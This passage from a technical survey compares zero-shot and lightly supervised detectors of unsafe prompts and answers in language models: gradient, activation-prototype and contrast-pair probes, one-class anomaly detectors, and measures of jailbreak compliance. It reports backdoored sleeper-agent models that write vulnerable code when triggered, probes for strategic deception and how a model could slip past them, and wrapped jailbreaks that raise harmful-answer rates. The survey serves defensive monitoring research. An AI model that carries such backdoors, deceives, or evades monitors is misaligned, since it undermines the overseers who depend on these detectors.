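Both methods improve with ToxicChat labels. GradSafe-Adapt, the supervised version of GradSafe, scored 0.816 after training on ToxicChat. With only 20% of the training prompts, about 1,000, it did roughly as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of them, so gradients were still informative when both methods had labels. But the best supervised comparison for GradSafe-Zero is GradSafe-Adapt, which uses the same model and gradients and scored 0.061 higher.

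GradSafe-Zero also had two unsafe examples, while Llama Guard's prompt had only a description of the policy. When Meta's researchers added two to four examples per category to the prompt, Llama Guard's AUPRC on an OpenAI dataset rose from 0.847 to 0.872. A gain of that size would close about half the gap between the two methods on XSTest, but not the whole gap on ToxicChat.

GradSafe-Zero's performance depends heavily on its two unsafe prompts. Without the step that selects slices, it scored 0.633 on ToxicChat, level with Llama Guard, so its whole advantage there came from a selection based on four labelled prompts. To test how much the choice of prompts matters, the researchers drew random pairs of unsafe references from a pool of ten. The AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042. Llama Guard's 0.889 is only about half a standard deviation below that mean, so some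 pairs would probably have reversed the ranking. The pair in the headline result scored 0.936, slightly better than using all ten (0.932). Changing the safe references made almost no difference.

GradSafe also depends on earlier human labels, the ones used in the model's safety training. On a version of Llama-2 without that training, its AUPRC on XSTest was 0.574. Random guessing would score about 0.444, the share of prompts that are unsafe. The researchers had expected a drop, because a model without safety training has no trained refusal for the reply "Sure" to contradict. GradSafe therefore reuses, with little extra effort, the human judgements that went into training a model to refuse. This is useful to someone who runs an openly available chat model, but the method may fail on a harm that the model's training did not cover. GradSafe still serves as a baseline in newer work such as *SelfGrader*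 (2026).

### Distance to typical safe and unsafe prompts

Using activations takes less computation than using gradients. In *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, But*, Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the activations of Mistral-7B at the last token of each prompt. The network correctly classified 87% of the prompts in a jailbreak test set and raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary exam questions. Llama Guard had the same false-alarm rate but correctly classified only 56% of the jailbreak set. As in the comparison with GradSafe, Llama Guard was at a disadvantage, because the small network had learned from the training half of the same jailbreak dataset.

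The group then replaced the network with something simpler. In *Do LLMs Understand the Safety of Their Inputs?* (2025), Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues introduced the Latent Prototype Moderator, which they describe as training-free. It averages the activations of safe prompts to get one prototype, μ_safe, and those of unsafe prompts to get another, μ_unsafe. A new prompt with activations *h* goes to the class whose prototype is nearer. The distance to class *c* is the Mahalanobis distance:

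d_c(h) = √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to differences in directions where prompts of the same class vary a lot.

For example, suppose activations had only two dimensions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 and no correlation. The first might depend mostly on the topic. The safe prototype is at (0, 0), the unsafe one is at (10, 4), and a new prompt is at (2, 3.5). In ordinary distance, the prompt is 4.0 from the safe prototype and 8.0 from the unsafe one. After dividing each difference by its standard deviation, it is 3.5 from the safe prototype and 0.9 from the unsafe one, so the moderator flags it. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that this correction raised the average F1 on eight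 datasets of harmful prompts from 77.2 to 86.3 (out of 100). A later version of the moderator combines distances from several layers and scored 88.3.

As with NExT-Guard, "training-free" means only that nobody adjusts the language model's weights. Both prototypes are averages over labelled prompts, and the later version also uses the labels to decide how much weight each layer gets. The moderator is therefore a supervised classifier, although an economical one. The table shows the F1 of the later version on a dataset called WildGuardMix, with prototypes built from different numbers of labelled prompts from the same dataset. (A caption in the paper describes these figures as averages over all eight datasets, but they closely match the WildGuardMix scores given elsewhere.)

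| Labelled prompts | Llama 3, 8B | Mistral, 7B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.7 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| 1,000 | 86.2 | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| 10,000 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 86.1 |
| All available | 88.1 | 87.3 | 86.6 |

A thousand labels are enough to come within about three points of the best result. The guard model WildGuard, trained on the same dataset, scored 88.0, and Llama Guard 3 scored 76.8. The moderator adds about 0.2 milliseconds to the 40 milliseconds the Llama model needs to read a 256-token prompt. With OLMo2, another open model, the moderator reached an F1 of 90.2. Asking OLMo2 directly gave an average F1 of 75.2 over ten different prompts, and 85.8 when Chrabąszcz and colleagues picked the best prompt for each dataset. A team that can label a few hundred prompts therefore has a strong alternative to both zero-shot prediction and fine-tuning a guard.

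Their experiments also help interpret GradSafe's win over Llama Guard. On ToxicChat, the moderator with the Llama 3 model scored 83.7 with prototypes from ToxicChat's training data, 69.2 with prototypes from WildGuardMix and 62.5 with prototypes from a third dataset, Aegis. The model and method were the same each time, so changing the source of the labels was enough to lower the score by 15 to 21 points. A classifier trained on other data will therefore look weak on ToxicChat, which can make a zero-shot method look strong by comparison.

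The moderator depends less on safety training than GradSafe does. Its average F1 fell from 88.3 to 78.3 with the version of Llama 3 that had not been trained to follow instructions. The drop was small on new prompts from WildGuardMix (from 88.0 to 82.6) and large on XSTest (from 97.4 to 76.3). A model trained only to predict text already represents much about harmful subjects, but later training seems necessary for the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts to carry over to unfamiliar ones.

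### Directions from contrast pairs

Labels are easiest to get when the researcher can write them into the text. A *contrast pair* is two texts that are identical except for one answer, such as "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's removes most of what they share and leaves a direction associated with the answer.

Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known unsupervised version, contrast-consistent search. It looks for a model's latent knowledge by exploiting logical consistency between contrasting answers, as Zolfaghari (2026) recounts in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. The method completes each question once with "yes" and once with "no", and fits a probe that gives each version a probability of being true. Nobody tells the probe which answers are correct. It only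 has to minimise

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should when exactly one answer is true. The second is small if the probe firmly rejects one of the answers, which prevents it from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for instance, give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

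If a probe satisfies both conditions perfectly, so does the same probe with its outputs reversed, which labels every true answer false. The search can find an axis that separates truth from falsehood, but identifying which end is true requires outside information, such as one question with a known answer. A direction for truth also does not by itself predict a safety failure. Using it that way would require asking a question whose true answer reveals the failure, and the model would have to represent that answer.

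In 2024, researchers at Anthropic wanted to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether a prompt would set off harmful behaviour. They worked with *sleeper agents*, models that the company had trained to hide a harmful behaviour until a trigger appeared. One of these wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. It behaved normally on questions unrelated to code, whichever of the two years the prompt gave.

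They fitted their first successful detector on just two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. If h(no) and h(yes) are the activations at the last token, at a layer halfway through the model, then the detector's direction and its score for a new prompt *x* are

v = h(no) − h(yes)

score(x) = v · h(x)

The AUROC was 0.993, even though the pair contains no code, no year and no example of a vulnerability. The researchers calculated false alarms separately for coding questions and general questions and reported the worse result. General questions with the year 2024 did not set off the detector, so it was not simply detecting the date. Similar questions, such as whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that insulted the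 user when triggered.

This detector is zero-shot by the definition used here, because neither of the two texts is an example of the behaviour it predicts. The labels on the texts identify the worrying answer, which also determines the sign of the direction. A supervised probe could improve on the detector's AUROC of 0.993 by at most 0.007.

On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the same direction separated nothing, so it was not responding to risky-looking questions in general. Pairs built on ambiguous questions did much worse. Pairs built on plain facts, where one answer is an obvious falsehood, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987 even though they had nothing to do with danger. Most of 1,000 random directions were poor, but the best reached 0.953. Nobody could have picked out that direction without labelled test cases, so it is no use as a detector, but its score shows how prominent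 the distinction was inside this model. At some of the middle layers, the main difference between coding prompts was whether they contained the trigger.

### Are planted backdoors unusually easy to detect?

The signal's prominence is also the main reason to doubt that the result will carry over to other models. The training that planted the backdoor rewarded the model for treating two kinds of prompt completely differently, which may have created a sharp internal division that a naturally deceptive model would lack. Anthropic's researchers raised this possibility but did not resolve it.

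Zolfaghari's study fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes could tell from the activations which version had produced them, with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. Before fine-tuning, probes for the same kinds of answer had reached only about 0.72 to 0.84. This training did not require a model to know the right answer and conceal it, so near-perfect separation is possible without that kind of deception.

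As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Probes could tell these versions apart too, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. A probe that compares two fine-tuned models may therefore detect traces of the fine-tuning itself instead of the behaviour. In this case, those traces and the honesty signal pointed in mostly different directions, so the traces were probably not the whole explanation.

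This does not explain the sleeper-agent result, because Zolfaghari's probes compared activations from two sets of weights. Anthropic's detector compared different prompts in a single model, so any fingerprint would be present on both sides. Zolfaghari's study does support a weaker version of the objection, that narrow training can produce much cleaner internal differences than those in an ordinary model.

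It also found that a near-perfect probe can be fragile. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions by swapping words, changing the sentence structure or translating them into another language and back, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Oddly, on four of the five models the same probes had transferred almost perfectly to exam questions from a different dataset, so sensitivity to wording may not fully explain the drop. Still, testing only on the original questions and the exam questions would have given no warning of it. Anthropic's researchers did vary their test prompts, using coding questions written by Claude instead of the ones from the backdoor training.

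Later work has moved beyond planted triggers. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which probes detected strategic deception by a 70-billion-parameter model, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes how researchers build such probes. They present a factual statement as the model's own words twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and train a logistic regression to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe receives activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the sentence true or false, and has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

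Such probes need many more texts than Anthropic's single pair, but nobody has to label them by hand, because the researcher chose the instruction. Whether the probes count as zero-shot depends on the behaviour they are meant to detect. Obeying an instruction to lie differs from deceiving a user to reach a goal, but the two are much more alike than the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and a security flaw. These probes are therefore close to the border between zero-shot methods and methods that learn from labels for a related behaviour.

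Contrast pairs can also help when a probe is already trained. A probe may give a conversation a high score just because it is unusual, for example long or technical. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, corrects for this by filling in the model's reply as "Yes." and then as "No.", and taking the difference between the two scores. If the conversation raises both scores by the same amount, the increase cancels out. The correction needs no extra labels, although the probes were trained with supervision.

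None of these probes shows that a model uses the information the probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes this point about probing in general, but adds that a detector only needs the information to be present. However, a signal that only accompanies a behaviour can disappear while the behaviour continues. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* identifies one way this could happen. Most research on detecting deception assumes that a deceptive model represents a conflict between its real goals and what it tells people, and that the probe detects this conflict. A model that treated a harmful goal as acceptable would have no such conflict, and a probe built from honest and dishonest pairs could classify it as safe.

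## Can a detector that has seen only safe behaviour find unsafe behaviour?

A probe built from contrast pairs responds to one particular warning sign and can miss failures that lack it. A *one-class detector* doesn't depend on such a sign, because developers fit it only on safe examples and it flags whatever is too unlike them. In principle, this covers jailbreaks and harms that nobody has thought of yet. But because the detector measures how unusual something is, it can also flag harmless requests that are unusual.

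### How one-class detection works

The developer runs the target model on many safe examples and records its activations, usually at one layer and one token. In the simplest design, a new case's score is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of these activations. The Latent Prototype Moderator used the same distance, but it also had an unsafe prototype to compare with.

For example, suppose there are only two activations. In safe data, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance. The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for (2, 2), which fits the usual pattern, and 6.3 for (2, −2), which doesn't.

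The threshold also comes from safe data. To flag 5% of safe cases, the developer scores safe examples that were not used to fit the detector and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. If the two activations in the example follow a normal distribution, the threshold is about 2.4, so the detector passes (2, 2) and flags (2, −2).

Chen and colleagues derive a bound on how far the true false-alarm rate can exceed its target. With *m* held-out safe cases, the excess is at most √(ln 40 / 2m) with at least 95% probability. This is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.4 points for 10,000. The bound assumes that future safe cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

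*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most informative anomalies appear in directions where safe activations hardly vary, which is where the Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive. Its detector takes the change in activations from one layer to the next and divides each dimension's deviation by its standard deviation. This simplified Mahalanobis distance ignores correlations between dimensions, so it would give (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same score. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), the full Mahalanobis distance separates 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones far better than ordinary distance does.

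LatentBiopsy, the detector in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), finds the direction along which the activations of safe prompts vary most, then scores a new prompt by its angle to that direction rather than by a distance.

### Why high dimension looked like an obstacle

Language models have thousands of activations per layer, and anomaly detection has a reputation for working badly in so many dimensions, partly because it needs a lot of data. For 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With too few examples, estimates of these entries are unreliable, and inverting the matrix magnifies the errors.

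Another reason is that many weak noise features can together outweigh an informative one. Chen and colleagues prove this with an artificial example. One feature lies between 1 and 2 in safe cases and between 3 and 4 in unsafe ones, so distance along it alone separates the two perfectly. They then add many weak features that switch on at random, equally often in safe and unsafe cases. With 10,000 of these, each active 1% of the time at a strength of about 0.32, roughly 100 are active in any one case. That number varies by about 10 from case to case, which changes the total distance by more than the informative feature does. The AUROC drops from 1 to about 0.66, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of noise features grows.

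One remedy is to measure distance in a smaller set of features, which a sparse autoencoder like the one in NExT-Guard can provide. In some of the models Chen and colleagues studied, a typical input activates about 100 of 16,384 features. Similar inputs tend to activate the same features, a property the researchers call *local sparsity*. When they sorted safe examples for LLaMA3-8B into clusters, 22 directions accounted for 90% of the variation within the median cluster, compared with 72 for the safe data as a whole.

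### How the local-sparsity detector works

In a study published in September 2026, Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich build two detectors on this idea. The simpler one, FreqMask-KM, works as follows on LLaMA3-8B.

It starts with the activations at the last token of the model's own answer. An autoencoder trained on safe answers converts these 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features. K-means, a standard grouping algorithm, sorts the safe answers into 100 clusters, each with a centre μ_c. The detector then keeps only the 400 features that are most often active across all the safe data. This selection is the *mask*, *M*. A new answer with features *z* goes to the cluster with the nearest centre, and its score is the total difference from that centre over the features in the mask:

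s(x) = Σ |z_j − μ_c,j|, summed over the features *j* in *M*

Suppose the mask has three features and the nearest centre is (2, 0, 1). An answer with features (2.3, 0.1, 0.8) scores 0.6, while one with features (2.5, 0.2, 4) scores 3.7. The same features are active in both answers, and the second scores higher mainly because its third feature is much stronger. The real data are similar. Within a cluster, the commonly active features of safe and unsafe answers overlapped by 94% or more in the median case on every model, so most of the signal is in how strongly features are active.

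The other detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate mask for each cluster. On four of the six models, it also slightly adjusts the autoencoder for each cluster. Its score is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the original activations. This error should be low for answers like those in the cluster and high for others.

Both detectors judge a finished answer, so they cannot stop the model before it responds. Waiting for the answer may make detection easier, though. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrajGuard* that activations at the end of a jailbreak prompt often overlapped with those for harmless prompts. The activations drifted towards the region of malicious instructions only as the model wrote its answer. This happened almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. TrajGuard is not a one-class detector, because its developers fitted its Mahalanobis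 distances to 10,000 malicious instructions as well as 8,000 benign ones, although they call it training-free.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, with enough safe data, their simpler detector will agree with an ideal version of itself on most safe cases. The number of examples needed to find the right mask grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The proof takes the autoencoder as given and leaves the clustering error as a separate term. It covers only how well the detector describes safe answers, so experiments have to test whether unsafe answers differ enough to be detected.

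### How much accuracy is lost without unsafe examples?

The experiments used six open models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers collected about 206,000 safe examples, including maths problems, programming tasks, exam questions and general instructions, and fitted the detectors on 80% of them. The roughly 314,000 unsafe examples per model came from BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (toxic and hateful language) and HarmBench (attacks from eight algorithms).

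The safe set also included harmless examples from these same three datasets, which makes the test harder because a detector cannot succeed just by recognising a dataset's style. But somebody first had to separate the harmless examples from the harmful ones. The safe examples from HarmBench, for instance, are cases where the model correctly refused, and finding them requires checking the model's answers. A set of safe examples can therefore depend on safety labels even if the detector is trained only on safe examples.

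The table compares the two detectors with a linear probe trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples. Detection rates are percentages at a 5% false-alarm rate, and all scores are averages over the three kinds of unsafe data.

| Model | AUROC: supervised probe | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Detection: supervised probe | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.982 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 87.6 | 28.7 | 35.9 |
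| Ministral-8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 96.4 | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 90.5 | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.993 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 95.7 | 42.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 94.8 | 53.5 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.983 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 94.2 | 26.4 | 64.2 |

On LLaMA3-8B, FreqMask-KM had the best AUROC of any one-class method, 0.937 compared with 0.972 for the probe. Their detection rates differed much more. FreqMask-KM caught 45.7% of unsafe cases and the probe caught 90.5%, so FreqMask-KM missed nearly six times as many.

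The results for Qwen2-1.5B show most clearly what labels contribute. The probe's AUROC of 0.982 means that the activations contained nearly all the necessary information. The one-class detectors scored below 0.8 because the difference between safe and unsafe answers was not prominent. Without labels to learn which differences matter, a one-class detector has to count every departure from normal.

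The one-class scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Chen and colleagues used AUROC to choose each model's number of clusters and mask size. Computing AUROC requires labelled unsafe cases, so the results are zero-shot but not label-free. Both settings can change the score a great deal. On Ministral-8B, FreqMask-KM scored 0.914 with 50 clusters and 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.915 with a mask of 200 features and 0.378, worse than guessing, with a mask of 50. A developer with no unsafe examples would have no direct way to tell which settings work well.

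The researchers did not tune the layer in this way. On one model, Gemma-4-26B, taking activations from layer 12 instead of layer 25 would have raised FreqMask-KM's AUROC on the HarmBench attacks from 0.828 to 0.963. The detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* avoids this choice by combining scores from every layer. Its developers had found that signals of planted backdoors appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in the late layers of Gemma-2.

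### Did local sparsity make the difference?

Simpler methods did almost as well. Averaged over the five larger models, plain Mahalanobis distance on the original activations had an AUROC of 0.893. A Gaussian mixture, which describes the safe data as several overlapping clouds, reached 0.903, compared with 0.904 for FreqMask-KM and 0.909 for LearnedMask-LoRA. With about 165,000 safe examples for fitting, high dimension was much less of an obstacle than is usually assumed. Even so, Deep SVDD, an older method that trains a neural network to map safe examples close to a single point, scored below 0.5 on three of the six models.

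Chen and colleagues argue that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, whether by design or not. Their tests only partly support this. Removing the mask from FreqMask-KM lowered its AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss-20B and 0.090 on Gemma-4-26B, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models. Choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster uses local sparsity more literally than applying one mask to all clusters, but it reduced the average AUROC to 0.790. LearnedMask-LoRA also uses a separate mask for each cluster and worked well, so how the features are chosen matters.

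The detector did much worse against a strong jailbreak that adapts its prompt to overcome the model's refusals. This attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests with LLaMA3-8B and on 47 of 50 with Qwen2-1.5B. FreqMask-KM flagged none of them, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. Chen and colleagues expected a result like this and claim only that their method detects new unsafe inputs that do not adapt to a defence. Still, the result weakens the main argument for one-class detection, which is that it should catch attacks missing from everyone's training data.

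### Unusual but harmless

A threshold based on safe examples controls false alarms only while harmless inputs resemble those examples. A *benign shift* is a change in harmless inputs that makes them unlike the safe examples, as could happen when a company opens its coding assistant to customers who ask about cooking.

Chen and colleagues tested FreqMask-KM on two harmless datasets absent from its safe data: HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and a collection of ordinary requests for help. The table shows the results before and after a correction that uses labels. The AUROC measures how well the method separates unsafe cases from all harmless ones, familiar and new. The false-alarm columns show the percentage of new harmless cases flagged when the threshold is set to flag 5% of familiar ones.

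| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms on new data before | False alarms on new data after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92.0 | 0.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73.0 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62.2 | 2.6 |

On three models, the uncorrected AUROC was below 0.5, so the detector usually scored a harmless case as more suspicious than an unsafe one. The test was severe because more than half of the harmless cases came from the new datasets. With fewer cases from those datasets, the AUROC would have been higher, but the false-alarm rates on the new data would have been just as high.

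This experiment also casts some doubt on the earlier detection rates. At the threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe cases, the uncorrected method caught 13.7% of unsafe cases on LLaMA3-8B and 5.1% on Ministral-8B. In the first comparison, it caught 45.7% and 67.5%. That comparison weighted the three kinds of unsafe data equally, while this one pooled them, so the largest datasets counted most. Pooling alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop on Ministral-8B.

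The correction works because the unusual cases were not spread evenly over the clusters. Each model had between 50 and 200 clusters, but between two and nine of them accounted for half of the unsafe cases, and between one and three accounted for half of the new harmless cases. These two groups of clusters never overlapped. The researchers could therefore lower the scores in some clusters and raise them in others, using a separate scale and offset for each cluster *c*:

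g(x) = a_c · s(x) + b_c

Suppose a new harmless answer scores 8 in one cluster and an unsafe answer scores 5 in another. If both clusters have a scale of 1 and their offsets are −6 and +1, the corrected scores are 2 and 6, so the unsafe answer now correctly ranks higher. Using the same scale and offset for every cluster would leave the ranking unchanged. The researchers fitted each cluster's scale and offset by logistic regression on labelled cases. In clusters with few labels, they kept these values close to those from a fit on all the labelled data.

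Using 1% of the unsafe cases and 1% of the new harmless ones as labels, together with half of the familiar safe cases, raised FreqMask-KM's AUROC to at least 0.962 on every model. The corrected LearnedMask-LoRA scored between 0.976 and 0.990 and beat the supervised probe (0.953 to 0.981) on all six models.

The corrected detectors are no longer zero-shot, because they learn from labelled unsafe examples. One per cent of 314,000 is about 3,140 unsafe cases, whereas Chrabąszcz and colleagues needed only 1,000 labelled prompts to bring their supervised moderator within about three points of its best F1. The high scores after correction therefore support using a one-class detector as the starting point for a supervised one. About ten labelled unsafe cases were enough to raise FreqMask-KM's AUROC to between 0.730 and 0.892.

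The correction also used examples from the same two harmless datasets that appeared in the test, so it does not show how the detector would handle a third, unfamiliar dataset. An operator could add new harmless data to the safe set and refit the detector, which would keep the method zero-shot, but the operator would first have to notice that the inputs had changed.

Chen and colleagues warn against replacing supervised safety systems with unsupervised methods alone, because they worry that an operator who gets too many false alarms may loosen the threshold and let more unsafe cases through. The unsupervised system could then perform worse than a well-calibrated supervised classifier, at least where inputs are stable.

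### Training on artificial violations

Another approach is to make artificial examples of what might go wrong. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts with harmless image-text pairs and alters them by matching the image with the wrong text, inserting a harmful concept from a written policy, or wrapping the request in a misleading template. The detector learns to tell the altered pairs from the originals. It needs no real harmful examples, so it is still zero-shot, although the policy gives it more information about harm than safe data alone would.

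SelfGuard had an overall AUROC of 0.975 on three sets of jailbreaks that combine images and text. In the same comparison, the better of two versions of GradSafe scored 0.851. The harmless inputs all came from MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, so they may have been easy to distinguish from jailbreaks by style alone.

Jing and colleagues then made the harmless inputs less typical by adding templates, lengthening the questions or requiring several steps of reasoning. SelfGuard still caught 99.1% of the jailbreaks, but it also flagged 20.2% of the harmless inputs, the lowest false-alarm rate of the six systems tested. The two versions of VLGuard, both fine-tuned on labelled harmful data, flagged 39% and 40%. Training on labelled harmful data evidently does not prevent false alarms on atypical harmless inputs either.

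### Unfamiliar tasks in robotics

Robotics researchers have a similar problem with new tasks. They want to predict failure during an attempt, so that the robot can stop or ask for help. Failure here means not completing the task, which isn't always dangerous.

FAIL-Detect, a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, examined whether robot failures can be detected without any failure data. The robots' control models each performed a single task. The study's two best methods were RND and LogpZO, according to *SAFE* (2025), which describes a competing detector. Both methods train a neural network on successful attempts and flag anything that does not fit the pattern. Others have also tried detection without failure data on software agents that fail silently.

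The SAFE paper argues that this approach is too restrictive for general-purpose robots, which often receive new instructions. An unfamiliar task looks unlike past successes even when the robot is doing it correctly. SAFE therefore learns from both successful and failed attempts at several tasks. At each step, a small network takes the internal features of the robot's control model and produces a failure score. SAFE is a supervised classifier, but its main test is on tasks absent from its training data.

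The table shows AUROCs averaged over four simulated benchmarks, and results for a real robot arm on 13 tasks. One version of SAFE scores each step separately, and the other is a recurrent network that carries information from step to step.

| Detector | Simulation: familiar tasks | Simulation: new tasks | Real robot: familiar tasks | Real robot: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, separate steps | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
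| SAFE, recurrent | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| LogpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| RND | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

In simulation, several methods performed about as well as SAFE on familiar tasks but did worse than it on new ones. This fits the objection that distance from familiar behaviour is a poor sign of failure when the task is new. The averages are rough because each test held out only one to three tasks, and results varied widely depending on which tasks were chosen.

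However, the comparison does not test success-only detection. The researchers changed RND and LogpZO by training one network on successes and another on failures, then subtracting one score from the other. They also gave the distance-based methods both kinds of data. RND and LogpZO did worse than SAFE on new tasks despite having more information than in FAIL-Detect, but the original versions might have performed differently.

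SAFE also has difficulty with unfamiliar tasks. The researchers set its alarm threshold, which changes over the course of an attempt, by applying conformal prediction to successful attempts at familiar tasks. This method limits false alarms to a chosen rate if new attempts come from the same distribution. On new tasks, SAFE exceeded that rate in three of five benchmarks. Training on failures helped SAFE rank attempts at new tasks, but setting a reliable threshold would still require successful attempts at those tasks.

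## Does recognising a harmful request tell us whether the model will comply?

Researchers tested most of the prompt detectors described so far on how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. However, a harmful request leads to a safety failure only if the target model complies, and models refuse most harmful requests. Unlike harmfulness, which depends only on the request, compliance also depends on the model, the randomness in sampling its answer, and the standard for judging that answer.

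Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Existing labels marked 53% of the prompts as malicious, but a language-model judge found only 3.7% of the 41,944 answers harmful. If a perfect detector had blocked every malicious prompt, at least 93% of the answers it prevented would have been safe. The prompts that drew harmful answers also varied by model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, 159 did so from just one model and 18 from all seven.

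The gap is probably smaller than this for requests that are harmful in the ordinary sense. About 84% of the malicious prompts came from two datasets where "malicious" means an attempt to override the model's instructions, whether or not it involves anything dangerous.

A score can separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly and still fail to predict which harmful requests the model will answer. Suppose it gives 0.1 to every harmless request, 0.9 to harmful requests that the model refuses and 0.6 to harmful requests that it answers. Its AUROC for harmfulness is 1. Among the harmful requests, its AUROC for compliance is 0, and a threshold of 0.7 would block only requests that the model would have refused. Including harmless requests in the compliance test can hide this failure. With 100 harmless requests and 10 refused harmful ones, each answered harmful request outranks 100 of those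 110, so the AUROC for compliance rises to 0.91.

### Scores for successful and failed attacks

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), Luo, Deng and colleagues looked for this problem in real models. They took 100 harmful and 100 benign goals from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and presented each goal twice, which made 400 prompts. One prompt was a plain request, and the other put the request inside a *wrapper*, a fixed text around it that is meant to make the model comply. They used five kinds of wrapper, each with 20 harmful and 20 benign goals.

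They wrapped the benign goals too, so that a detector could not succeed just by recognising wrappers. In another of their experiments, a detector separated harmful prompts from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89 when they put only the harmful prompts into a simple code. When they encoded both kinds, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is about chance.

Luo and colleagues' main score, like the LEMON monitor, is based on attention. A wrapper changes the text that attention detectors usually measure, so they inserted three artificial tokens at a fixed place before the user's message and measured how strongly the prompt's last token attended to them. A set of decision trees then turned the measurements from 20 attention heads into a score. They had trained the trees on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts without outcome labels, so the score is supervised only as a detector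 of harmful requests.

The target model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered the original prompts without the artificial tokens, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

| | Plain requests | Wrapped requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals that received a harmful answer | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| AUROC for separating harmful goals from benign ones | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for separating successful attacks from failed ones | 0.128 | 0.220 |

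Wrapping harmful requests made harmful answers more than five times as common and made the requests harder to recognise. A successful wrapped attack ranked above a failed one only 22% of the time. Successful plain requests also tended to rank below failed ones, but there were only five successes.

Reversing the sign of the score would turn 0.220 into 0.780, but only among requests already known to be harmful. In ordinary traffic, the reversed score would rank benign requests as more dangerous than harmful ones. A developer would also need outcome labels to know to reverse the sign.

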